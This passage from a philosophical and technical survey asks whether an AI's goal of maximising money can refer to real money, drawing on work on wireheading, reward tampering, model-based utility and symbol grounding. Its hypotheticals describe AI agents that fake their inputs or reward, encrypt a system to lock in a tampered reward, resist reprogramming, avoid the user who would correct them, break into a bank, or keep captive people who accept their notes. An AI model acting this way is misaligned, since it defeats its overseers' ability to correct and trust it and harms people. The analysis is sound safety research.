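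Searle's main rivals define money functionally, as whatever serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account, whether or not anyone thinks of it as money. An older alternative comes from the economist Carl Menger, whose account of the logical structure of money, as Tieffenbach explains, differs from Searle's. In Menger's account, traders in a barter economy start to accept goods that they expect to pass on easily. The more traders accept a good, the easier it becomes to pass on, until nearly everyone accepts it. Each trader acts from self-interest, and nobody has to give the good a special status. But self-interest doesn't easily explain the rights and duties that come with money, such as a creditor's duty to accept it in payment of a debt.

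In the economy described earlier, where machines pay one another in computing credits, an AI would behave differently depending on which approach it followed. On a functional account, the credits are money because they function as money. On Searle's account, they are money only if some community recognises them as such, and it is unclear whether a community of trading programs could do that.

A designer might try to avoid the philosophy by having the AI count whatever ordinary people mean by money. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) tested what people mean, using some cases close to the unfamiliar futures in the table. In the first study, 195 people read about "post-America", a society living in the rubble after an epidemic, where the Federal Reserve and the Treasury no longer exist and people trade with cigarettes or shells. Participants saw a picture of a dollar bill and rated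 "This is money" from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree).

The average rating was 3.75, close to the midpoint of 3.5, but few people were undecided. About 37 per cent gave the bill a 6 and about 28 per cent gave it a 1. They had understood the story, because the same people gave an average of only 1.57 to the statement that dollar bills count as money in post-America. The shells or cigarettes that people were trading with got an average of 4.48 as money. Familiarity with dollars doesn't explain the split, because a second study found much the same results using an invented island whose people had replaced X-shaped metal objects with shells. Across the two studies, about 40 per cent of participants went only by an object's current role in society, 25 per cent only by what its makers had intended it for, and 30 per cent accepted either.

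A third study tested the disagreement between Searle and the functional account. It described eight objects to participants, varying whether their makers had intended them as money, whether the community recognised them as money and whether people traded with them. Real objects can have some of these properties without the others. Everyone recognises a one-cent euro coin as money, though people rarely spend one, while prisoners have traded with cigarettes and packets of ramen. Recognition had the largest effect, raising ratings by about 2 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. Only recognition was enough by itself to lift an object above the midpoint. This fits Searle's account better than its rivals, but about 42 per cent of participants belonged to a group that treated use alone as enough.

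The participants classified objects in very short stories online, and Guala and colleagues leave open whether such judgements reveal what money is. If Searle is right, people's judgements partly determine what money is, whereas on a functional account everyone could be mistaken. Either way, the results are discouraging for a designer who wants the AI to defer to ordinary usage. People agree about the money in their pockets but give opposite answers about a dollar bill in a society that no longer uses dollars, and an AI in an unfamiliar future would need to answer that sort of question.

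### When nobody uses money any more

In the last column of the table, the people have gone or stopped trading, and the AI is left with vaults, ledgers and printing presses. On Searle's account, there is no money in this world. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, uses the term "warrantless goals" for goals that turn out to have no foundation, such as finding his sister when he doesn't have one. The AI is in much the same position as a machine searching for the sister, although dollars did once exist. If its utility function counts dollars and there can be no more dollars, every plan scores zero. The AI still chooses a plan with the highest score, but all the plans tie. The argument that a maximiser keeps pursuing its goal in unfamiliar futures isn't wrong in this case, but it no longer predicts what the AI will do.

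The designers could avoid this by making the AI count physical notes, whatever anyone thinks of them. If any note of the right design qualified, the AI would keep printing until it ran out of paper. The designers could also require that notes come from the authorised printer. Guala and colleagues point out that a dollar bill made by a private individual is counterfeit, because only recognised manufacturers can create real ones. If no recognised manufacturer were left, the AI could only collect the surviving notes and protect them from damage. A functional definition would allow money to exist among machines, but then the AI might run two programs that passed tokens back and forth, and the designers would have needed to decide in advance whether that counted as an economy.

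If dollars exist only while people treat them as dollars, a capable maximiser would probably make sure that some people always do. Those people wouldn't have to be numerous, prosperous or free. Shulman expected the AI to keep only as much of the Federal Reserve as its definition of a dollar required, and it could treat the public the same way. A few hundred captives who had learned to accept its notes might satisfy a carelessly written version of Searle's formula.

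Another option is to fix prices on the day the AI starts work, so that a barrel of oil or a tonne of steel always keeps that day's value. The function would then be defined even in an empty world, but the AI's goal would be to collect oil and steel, not money. Tyler could accept this, since he had already moved from dollars to real resources. His claim looks fairly strong for stocks of physical goods but much weaker for dollars.

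Diamond is easier to define than money. A diamond is a crystal of carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, and it would still be a diamond if nobody were left to call it one. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about iron, which is easy to define because it is a common pattern in nature. A diamond maximiser could still fail if its picture of physics changed, but it couldn't turn glass into diamond by taking over an institution or persuading people to treat glass as diamond. A money maximiser could do something very similar, because what counts as money depends on people and institutions that the AI could influence.

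## Whether a utility function can be about the world and not the agent's inputs

Choosing diamonds as the goal might avoid the trouble with money, but the designer would still have to make a utility function count them. Some critics think no one can do this, because a program only ever works on data. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied risks from advanced AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded that people in this debate were confusing two kinds of utility. Economists use one kind to predict, inaccurately, what people will choose. The other is a mathematical function inside an AI, which takes in a description of the world and refers to real things only "if you read stuff into it that is not there". The commenter expected a capable machine that maximised such a function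 to eventually alter the function's inputs. The commenter also thought it might be logically impossible for a machine to maximise something in the world itself if the machine was part of that world.

In 2008 Tim Tyler was confident that a capable machine would refuse counterfeit utility, but in 2011 he sounded less sure. He asked how anyone would tell a system to maximise temperature rather than "some kind of proxy or perception of temperature". A heating system could get a very high reading by holding a lit match to its thermometer. Tyler didn't think the problem was urgent, because he expected wireheading to become serious only relatively late, after machines had already done a lot of good.

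The commenter was right that a utility function takes in only descriptions, much as a human brain has only nerve signals to work with. But it takes another step to conclude that the agent will alter its inputs. If the agent predicts what the thermometer will read, holding a match to the thermometer looks excellent, but if it predicts how warm the room will be, doing so is nearly worthless. Both kinds of prediction are data in the machine's memory, so knowing that the function works on data doesn't tell us which of these agents the designers have built.

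### Scoring observations and scoring a model

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history, h, is the record of all its actions and observations so far. With observation-based utility, the score depends only on what the agent has perceived:

U(h) = u(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ is the first observation and xₜ is the latest. In reinforcement learning, each observation includes a reward, and the utility is the latest reward.

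Model-based utility takes two steps. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent use its history to infer a model of its environment, q, and then calculate utility from that model. Slightly simplified, his definition is:

U(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, q) × u(s)

Here s is a possible state of the environment, including parts the agent can't see, and P(s | h, q) is the model's probability for that state given the history.

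Suppose the money-making AI holds $1,000, overwrites its balance display and then sees the figure 1,000,000. Its observation-based utility is 1,000,000. Its model-based utility is about 1,000, because the history includes the overwriting as well as the reading, and under the model the AI almost certainly still holds $1,000. If the history contained only observations, the model might well imply that the AI was rich. This is why Hibbard makes model-based utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

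Hibbard thinks people already work this way. When his dogs are out of sight, he judges that they are reasonably happy because, in his mental model of the house, they are resting in the kitchen. When he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

### The delusion box

The best-known formal case for the sceptics is Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). It studies agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and would need unlimited computing power. The paper puts a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. One part of each action acts on the environment, and the other is a program that the box runs on whatever the environment sends back. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything.

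A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects to earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P, and honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice once

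P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that sure.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations meet the goal, and the utility halves with every step of delay. It uses the box because faking success is usually quicker. If the shortest fake takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent will use the box as soon as it believes the probability that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility each time it predicts its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to produce a sequence of observations that the agent can predict without error.

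Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it would learn very little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Its utility is also calculated from its past actions and observations. So Ring and Orseau's own results show that an agent whose utility function uses only data need not deceive itself.

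Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they lack full proofs for some of them. But the result for reinforcement learning is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to an AI whose utility is the figure on its balance display.

An AI that had faked its inputs might still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box had the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code running. Once it can give itself the maximum reward at every step, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. A money-making AI with a permanently faked balance would no longer need to trade, but it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it.

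### Judging the future by the present function

*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed agents that maximise a utility function instead of a reward. Their designers define this function over whole histories of interaction, and the agents use it to compare possible futures. In an online discussion of the paper, Curt Welch objected that this was still reward maximisation. He argued that any real machine needs hardware to calculate expected value, so one part of the machine calculates a number and another part picks actions to make that number large. Dewey answered that his agent judges futures by its present utility function, not by the utility it will assign later.

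*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximisers aside and assumes a future advanced AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the paper does not explain how to build such a machine.

Two formulas in Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, make Dewey's distinction exact. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the sum of its future rewards:

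Σₖ γᵏ × rₖ

Here rₖ is the reward signal at step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The alternative, which Everitt and Hutter call simulation optimisation, is to maximise

Σₖ γᵏ × Rₜ(hₖ)

where hₖ is the history the agent predicts up to step k, and Rₜ is the reward function it has now, at step t. The state of the world affects the observation, the reward function turns the observation into a reward, and the reward signal carries the result to the agent. An agent using the top formula can raise its score by interfering anywhere along this chain. With the bottom formula, it gains nothing by changing its future reward function or reward signal, because neither appears in the sum.

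Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in the computer's memory that matches its reward almost perfectly. It sets the variable to an enormous value, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower the value. The agent could do this even while carefully preserving its goal, because the goal of maximising the reward signal gives it no reason to preserve the function that is supposed to generate the signal.

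A theorem supports the part of the argument about self-modification. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text and could exploit a bug in the interface to set its utility to 1 permanently. They concluded that the ability to make such changes is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates their effects and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard had proved that at least one best strategy leaves the utility function unchanged, and the 2016 paper extends this result to essentially every best strategy.

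The agent's current reward function may still be wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. The best strategy for a standard agent is to change its reward function so that both count, then collect everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its current function and anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

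An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function may still fake its observations. If the function scores what a camera will show, a picture taped over the lens can still score very well. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that simulation optimisation leaves this problem open. To remove the incentives both to change the function and to fake observations, designers must make the agent apply its present function to the predicted state of the world.

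| What the agent maximises | Does it gain by changing its reward signal or reward function? | Does it gain by faking its observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Its future reward signal | Yes | Yes |
| Its present function, applied to predicted observations | No | Yes |
| Its present function, applied to the predicted state of the world | No | No, if the model is accurate and the function reads it correctly |

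In principle, a function of actions and observations can also exclude every kind of deception by rewarding the agent only for following one exact series of steps that is sure to complete the task. Everitt and colleagues' example uses a version of the grid where the agent can fake what it sees, and the steps are to move up, move right and stop. But designers who could write such a function would already know how to do the task, and would usually find it easier to program the steps directly.

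### Why a model-based agent would leave its sensors alone

One of the two examples in Hibbard's 2012 paper amounts to guessing the position of a coin. Someone tosses the coin every fourth step, and it stays put in between. At each step, the agent guesses the coin's position at the next step and scores 1 if it is right. The agent watches the coin through a camera, but it can replace the camera's picture with one of its own.

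If the agent leaves the camera alone, it can be sure of three guesses out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it replaces the picture permanently, it loses track of the coin and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the camera alone. An agent that scored 1 whenever its guess matched the picture would replace the picture, because it could get a perfect score by showing itself whatever it had guessed.

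The agent learns without being told that the coin and the picture are different things. During learning, it sometimes replaces the picture for a step or two and then restores the camera, and the earlier picture comes back. It can explain this only if something other than the picture has kept its position, so its model includes a hidden variable for the coin. In Hibbard's other example, the utility depends on a variable that never appears in the agent's observations, so the agent has to infer it from two variables that do.

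Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a general rule, but a basic rule of probability suggests why the result should extend beyond them. Suppose an agent is considering an action, a, that will affect what it sees next. Then:

Σₓ P(x | h, a) × [Σₛ P(s | h, a, x) × u(s)] = Σₛ P(s | h, a) × u(s)

The left side is the average, over each possible observation x, of the utility the agent would calculate after seeing x. The right side is the utility it expects now, which does not depend on x. So an agent cannot expect to raise its estimate just by arranging to see something pleasant, and has to make a better state of the world more likely.

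Suppose the money-making AI has finished a trade that left it with either $1,000 or $3,000, each with probability one half, and it has not yet checked its balance. If it looks at an accurate display, it will come to believe it has either $1,000 or $3,000, which average $2,000. If it first rigs the display to show a million dollars, it will remember doing so and still estimate its holdings at $2,000. Rigging the display gains the AI nothing and deprives it of the true figure, which would have helped it choose its next trade.

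Erasing the memory of the rigging would not help either. The AI's later self might then believe it was a millionaire, but the AI decides by predicting how much money it will have, and it still predicts $2,000 on average. Tomasik's rough test for telling the two kinds of agent apart is whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. Only an agent that evaluates afterwards can choose an action that rewrites the evaluation.

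The loss of useful information matters only while the agent has something left to learn. Hibbard points out that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent that already had an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would place no extra value on further observations. It would then have no reason either to use the delusion box or to avoid it. Markets can't be predicted this way, so a trading AI that blinded itself would soon lose money.

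All of this depends on an accurate model. In a later note, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. He thinks an agent with errors like that would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is probably true of large errors, but a small, specific one might do no harm until the agent found a way to exploit it. For example, if the AI's model treated a certain kind of account statement as always correct, the AI would predict that forging one would make it rich.

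### Attaching the utility to the right part of the model

In Hibbard's approach, designers write a specification of what they want, and an algorithm searches the agent's learned model for a structure that fits it. They cannot write the utility function in terms of the model's variables because the agent has not learned those variables yet. The specification can include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In the coin example, it is "the environment variable that is observed", which fits only the coin. Hibbard suggests that designers could specify much more complex things in the same way, including a person's health or a business's debts and earnings. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and does not describe them.

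Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may fit nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. It may also fit several things. A good model of a business would include the figure on the balance display, the bank's record, the business's legal claim on the bank and the goods the business could buy. A specification such as "the quantity that rises when a customer pays and falls when we buy something" would fit all four reasonably well. If the algorithm picked the bank's record, the agent would keep its sensors working and protect its utility function from tampering, but it would also break into the bank and increase the recorded balance.

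Like Shulman's AI with the oil bank, this agent is not deceiving itself. The bank's record is a physical pattern in a real computer, so the agent's goal is about something in the world. Model-based utility can remove an agent's reason to fool its own senses, but it doesn't stop the goal from being tied to the wrong thing in the world. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2019 paper. Their designs keep the agent from benefiting from tampering, but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

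They also point out that a reward function can misread a model that contains the right thing. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that a payment has arrived as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old order would then favour the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its predictive model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores such future changes when it plans would not have that incentive, provided that its reward function is fixed and its predictive model affects the world only through its actions. Their design still works only if the reward function correctly identifies, from the agent's beliefs, whether the agent has completed the task. If the function misreads some beliefs, the agent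 may act to bring about those beliefs in itself. The probability rule above does not prevent this, because it assumes that the agent's own model supplies the interpretation. Matching a goal to a changing model is harder when the new model no longer contains the old objects.

A model trained just to predict observations will represent real dollars separately from the displayed balance only if the difference could affect something the agent might see. In business it often does, for example when a bank refuses a payment that the displayed balance should have covered. In the grid example, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over parts of its lens, but trying to add a fifth picture clears the lens and shows the true positions again. To predict what the agent would see after that, a model would have to keep track of where the diamonds really were. The model could not learn to distinguish a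 counterfeit from the real thing if no possible observation could reveal the difference.

Many learning systems do not fit this design. "Model-free" agents learn how much reward to expect from each action without building an explicit model of their environment. Everitt and Hutter found no way to separate prediction from evaluation in such agents, which simulation optimisation requires. They also raise the possibility that a clever agent would build new sensors and limbs, use those to act in the world, and feed fabricated, pleasing inputs to its original sensors. Their theoretical agents do not do this, because they search only for ways to use their original sensors and actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that a practical machine would not do it either.

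Yampolskiy concluded in 2013 that wireheading was still an unsolved problem for self-improving optimisers above a certain level of ability. The later work does not contradict him if a solution means a method for building a safe machine, because Hibbard's agents are tiny and the general results assume a great deal about how an agent represents its world and its goal. But the LessWrong commenter's stronger claim, that a capable maximiser would inevitably tamper with its inputs, is false. Whether it tampers depends on what its utility function scores, and some agents in the examples do better by leaving their inputs alone.

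The commenter's other point holds in a weaker form. Nothing in the mathematics of a utility function makes one of its variables stand for dollars. That connection has to come from how the agent learns its model and how the designers attach the goal to that model. Whether any such connection amounts to real reference is a further question. But it is at least logically possible for an agent inside the world to have a goal that depends on something other than its own sensors.

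Tyler's question about temperature now has a partial answer. An agent that experiments with a thermometer can learn that holding a match to it raises the reading without warming the room, so its model will contain the reading and the room's temperature as separate variables. If its utility depends on the room's temperature, it won't use the match. But this doesn't explain how its designers could make sure that its utility depends on the room's temperature and not the reading, when they did not write the model and may not be able to read it.

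## What could make an internal symbol refer to money

An AI may represent its dollars and its displayed balance with separate variables, but this separation doesn't explain what makes one of them refer to dollars. Philosophers have tried to explain reference by what a machine can recognise with its senses, by the causes that connect a symbol to things outside the machine, and by the job for which evolution or training selected the symbol. None of these theories easily explains why a variable such as "dollars_held" would mean "money" and not "money or a good counterfeit".

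### Recognising dollars

Harnad's 1990 proposal ties symbols to learned detectors in three stages. As Taddeo and Floridi explain in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the machine first forms internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. It then judges how much these copies differ. Finally, it gives one name to a whole class of inputs, ignoring the differences that don't matter. A machine could learn to recognise dollar bills this way, from the portraits, the ink and the feel of the paper.

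Most dollars are in bank accounts, though, and a bank deposit doesn't look like anything. Harnad's answer is that only some words need a direct link to the senses. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek* (2025), his published exchange with a chatbot, distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. An agent grounds a word directly by learning, through trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the kind of object the word names. It grounds a word indirectly by learning it from a definition whose words it has already grounded. The directly grounded vocabulary can be small, because about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. An AI could then, in principle, learn "bank deposit" from a textbook if it had already learned through its senses what people, goods and swaps are.

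Harnad, Angelo Cangelosi and others tried this on a very small scale. Their neural network received images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles through an artificial retina of 49 units. It learned to sort the shapes and then to name them. After that it learned new words, such as "symmetric", purely from combinations with names it had already learned, as in "square is symmetric".

Counterfeits are a problem for both kinds of grounding. A forger copies the features that a detector responds to. A definition such as "a note issued by the Federal Reserve" excludes forgeries, but the AI still needs some way to tell which notes it covers. Harnad accepts that all categories outside logic and mathematics are approximate, and that new data may force a revision. People can manage with approximate categories because they keep revising them. But a maximiser with an approximate detector built into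 its utility function would have a reason to resist revision, so an AI could fully meet Harnad's standard for grounding and still not have a well-grounded concept of money.

### Causes outside the machine

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker's ability to recognise something does not settle what the speaker's word refers to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and images when they said "water", but the person on Earth was talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ. Putnam concluded that reference depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, a view called externalism. Reference also depends on other speakers. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his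 word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his language community could tell them apart.

Suppose one trading AI learns on a real exchange and a duplicate learns in a simulator that pays in play money. On an externalist account, the "dollars_held" entry refers to dollars in the first AI and to play money in the second, even though the programs are identical bit for bit. Externalism also helps with counterfeits, because if the AI's symbol means whatever currency experts would accept as a dollar after a full examination, a forged note isn't a dollar even when the AI can't tell the difference.

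It is hard to say which causes count. On the simplest causal theory, a symbol refers to whatever makes the system use it. The AI could then never be wrong, because a forged note that increased the entry would be one of its causes, and the entry would mean "money or a good counterfeit". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Putnam and Saul Kripke avoid it by letting an early sample fix the reference, which later speakers inherit. But a dollar bill is a printed rectangle, a liability of the Federal Reserve and something shops accept, and pointing at it doesn't show which of these a future dollar has to be. Dollars also have no shared hidden structure to look for, as chemists could with samples of water.

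Another objection, more important for predicting behaviour, is that reference in Putnam's sense doesn't settle what a maximiser will do. Suppose someone moves the simulator-trained AI to the real exchange. At first, its entry would presumably still refer to credits, but the AI would make the same trades as its duplicate and earn the same dollars. Conversely, an AI's word "dollar" might refer to dollars because the AI got the word from people, while the quantity it maximised followed the displayed balance. The argument that an AI will pursue dollars in an unfamiliar future depends on how its predictions and scores respond when dollars and balances differ.

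### What training selected the symbol to do

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explain what a symbol refers to by the function its history has given it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. On this kind of account, an internal state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about, so it can be wrong. If training strengthened the AI's entry because it kept track of payments, and a forged note later increases it, the entry misrepresents how much the AI has been paid.

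The usual test case is a frog that sees a small dark patch move across its field of vision and snaps up a metal ball. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) applies this case to the goals of machines. The frog's brain was wrong if it signalled "fly", but right if it signalled "small dark flying thing" or just "spot on the retina". Where frogs evolved, all three nearly always occurred together, so selection favoured a response to all of them. Millikan would ask what the rest of the animal needs from the signal. The frog's digestion needs food, which a metal ball isn't, so on this view the signal was wrong.

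This reply works less well for money, because a good enough counterfeit does everything for its holder that real money does. Suppose the AI receives 1,000 payments during training, including 10 forgeries that nobody notices, and spends all 1,000 equally well. The parts of the AI that use the entry depend on having something sellers will accept, and sellers accepted the forgeries. Training therefore strengthened the entry as much for each forgery as for each real payment. This history fits "money or a counterfeit good enough to spend" better than it fits "money". Without the forgeries, it would fit both equally well.

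Dretske thought that learning could narrow down what a creature's signal means. If a creature has a fixed set of ways to detect flies, its signal can always be read as meaning only "one of these sensory patterns". But if it keeps learning new ways, there is no fixed list, so "fly" becomes the better interpretation. Petersen combines this with Daniel Dennett's view that there may be no exact fact about what a simple frog's signal means. As a creature gains more senses and more resourceful behaviour, fewer interpretations remain plausible. A frog that left a pond where it kept catching metal balls would much more plausibly be thinking about flies.

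Petersen makes the same suggestion about goals. If a paperclip maximiser tapes pictures of paperclips over its cameras, its reward signal might be about what the designers intended, about paperclips or about camera data, all of which lie on the same chain of causes. He proposes rewarding the machine through several different kinds of signal, such as images of paperclips, the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on the pile, so that together they point to real paperclips. A money-making AI's reward could similarly depend on the display, a supplier's confirmation of payment, the delivery of goods and an outside audit.

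Each extra signal would rule out some fakes, but the design doesn't guarantee that an AI couldn't learn to fake all four and still be rewarded. Petersen sees human evolution as a warning. It gave people many separate rewards that on average led them to reproduce, but people might still pursue those rewards in ways that prevent reproduction altogether.

### Meaning from the designers

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them fail what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, a machine may start with sensors, algorithms and other abilities, but it may not have any meanings built in, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings.

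Harnad's proposal fails because a network that learns from labelled examples gets its categories from whoever chose the labels. In the experiment with shapes, a teacher who already knew the right answers trained the network. A network without labels still needs built-in biases, and someone has to check whether its groupings make sense. Another of the eight proposals has a machine sort its data by whatever helps with its task, but the machine does not work out for itself what counts as helping. Ron Sun's program CLARION learns by trial and error, but its programmer chooses the tasks, goals and rewards. Sun suggested that such machines could evolve. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the programmer would then be writing the formula that determines which ones survive.

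The money-making AI fails this test as soon as its designers give it a goal. This is a smaller problem for them than it sounds. Taddeo and Floridi ask how a machine could ground its symbols by itself, from scratch, and don't deny that engineers could build one whose symbols have some sort of grounding. Designers who want an AI to pursue dollars want it to use their meaning of "dollar" rather than work out its own, so they intend to supply the meaning from outside.

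*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) argues that no solution can meet the condition, including Floridi and Taddeo's own later one. Their solution uses simple machines, such as one that follows a wall, whose symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that accompany the machine's actions. They claim that it meets the condition because the machine has no goals that would supply a standard of success. Müller replies that if the machine has no goals, nothing it does counts as success or failure, so it cannot use a symbol rightly or wrongly, and there is no more meaning in it than in a sunflower turning towards the sun. He adds that if it does have goals, it has the kind of resource that Floridi and Taddeo objected to in other people's systems.

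Müller concludes that researchers need to rethink what the problem is and what part a system's goals play in it. He separates the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning from the easy problem of how to explain what meaning does and reproduce it in machines. He ties the hard problem to consciousness and recommends working on the easy one. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) includes goals in its definition of grounding. Under this definition, an agent grounds a symbol by updating its world model as it experiences contexts where the symbol is relevant, and the agent's goals guide what counts as relevant.

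For a maximiser, this threatens to become circular. If an agent's goals help to determine what its symbols mean, something else has to determine its goals. The designers of the money-making AI wrote its goal as maximising "dollars_held", but that instruction can't define the symbol it uses. The symbol's meaning has to come from outside the formula, either from the training that shaped the entry or from what the machine would do if balances no longer matched the dollars held.

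### The encyclopaedia in Linear A

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, treats symbol grounding as a practical problem that algorithms need to solve at least partly. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, so the book is almost useless by itself. He then adds a much shorter document that, like the Rosetta Stone, gives the same texts in a known and an unknown language, here English and Linear A. It is just long enough for someone to learn the language. With both documents, an English speaker has a complete encyclopaedia they can use, though nearly all the information was in the unreadable one. When people forgot Linear A, the encyclopaedia kept the same amount of information in the mathematical sense but lost its connection to the world.

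Armstrong describes this connection with what he calls grounding maps. Let g₁ be the map from features of the world to the Minoan author's symbols, and let g₂ be the map from the same features to an English reader's symbols. The short document supplies

g₂ ∘ g₁⁻¹

A document translating Linear A into English goes from each Linear A word to the feature of the world it stood for, then to the English word for that feature. It can be short because the author and the reader had each already connected their words to the same world. Armstrong contrasts this with randomly generated text. A key could turn that text into truths about the world, but the key itself would have to contain essentially all of those truths.

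An AI builds its model of markets by interacting with the real world, so the model is more like the Minoan encyclopaedia than the random text. A fairly short key might therefore be enough to find the model's symbol for dollars, which gives some reason to hope that the matching algorithm Hibbard assumed can be built.

The relations among an agent's symbols also provide evidence of what they mean. In Armstrong's example, we think that an agent's symbol "gavagai", a word invented by the philosopher W. V. Quine, means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. "Gavagai" probably means a rabbit if the agent gives snark a probability near 1 whenever gavagai is present, and a meal if that probability is near 0. Similarly, if an AI expects one of its variables to fall to zero when a bank collapses with its computers still running, that variable probably doesn't refer to the bank's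 record.

Some ambiguities in a symbol's meaning don't affect an agent's behaviour until it meets something new. An agent that has only seen white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean "white rabbit", or it might use the word to mean "rabbit" and believe that all rabbits are white. Either way, it would behave the same in every situation it had met so far.

Armstrong then does without the map from the world, because agents have only imperfect features of their own, and because the world need not contain a sharply defined category such as "human being". Instead, each agent grounds its symbols in its own history of inputs and outputs. An agent B can ask whether another agent's symbol is grounded by comparing it with one of B's own features. Let a be B's interpretation of the other agent's symbol, b one of B's own features, and Q the probability that B assigns. In slightly simplified notation,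 B considers the symbol perfectly grounded if there is some b for which

Q(a = n | h) = Q(b = n | h)

for every value n and every history h that B might have. Suppose B is an auditor, a is the AI's "dollars_held" entry and b is the number of dollars the company can actually spend. The entry is perfectly grounded, for this auditor, if her expectations about the entry would match her expectations about spendable dollars whatever she learned.

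Armstrong thinks this condition is usually far too strong. If agents A and B are counting the people in a room, B should trust A's count when only A is in the room, but not when only B is. Even an agent in the room could miscount if the light was poor and one of the "people" was a convincing robot. So he replaces the question of whether an agent's symbols are well grounded with a more specific one: "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?"

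The auditor could answer that question by comparing the AI's entry with several quantities in different situations.

| Situation | AI's entry | Display | Bank's ledger | Dollars the company can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone has altered the display | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The bank has collapsed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

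She would conclude that the entry is grounded as the ledger balance in all three situations, but as spendable dollars only in the first two. This is much more useful to a designer than a verdict on whether the AI "really" refers to money, because it shows where the AI's goal will go wrong.

The method can still mislead her. Armstrong points out that B works with its own interpretation of the other agent's symbols, which could be quite wrong about what happens inside that agent. If an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, B might treat the combination as a single feature called "cold" and use it to predict the temperature very well, although the agent has no such feature. That does no harm if B only wants to know the temperature. But a designer who attached a utility function to the supposed "cold" feature would really be attaching it to fear and disgust, which might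 later stop tracking the temperature. The auditor also can't test situations that nobody has thought of, which are the ones where a well-grounded concept has to hold. Even with a complete answer, she would know what the entry tracks, but not whether the AI's actions aim at it.

### Whether a language model's words refer

If a company builds its money-making AI from a large language model, the AI may not have an entry called "dollars_held". Its nearest equivalent may be a pattern of numbers that the model learned mostly from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in its final form in February 2026, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that such patterns can refer to things outside language. They set two conditions, which combine the causal and selection theories. The pattern must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given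 it the function of carrying that information.

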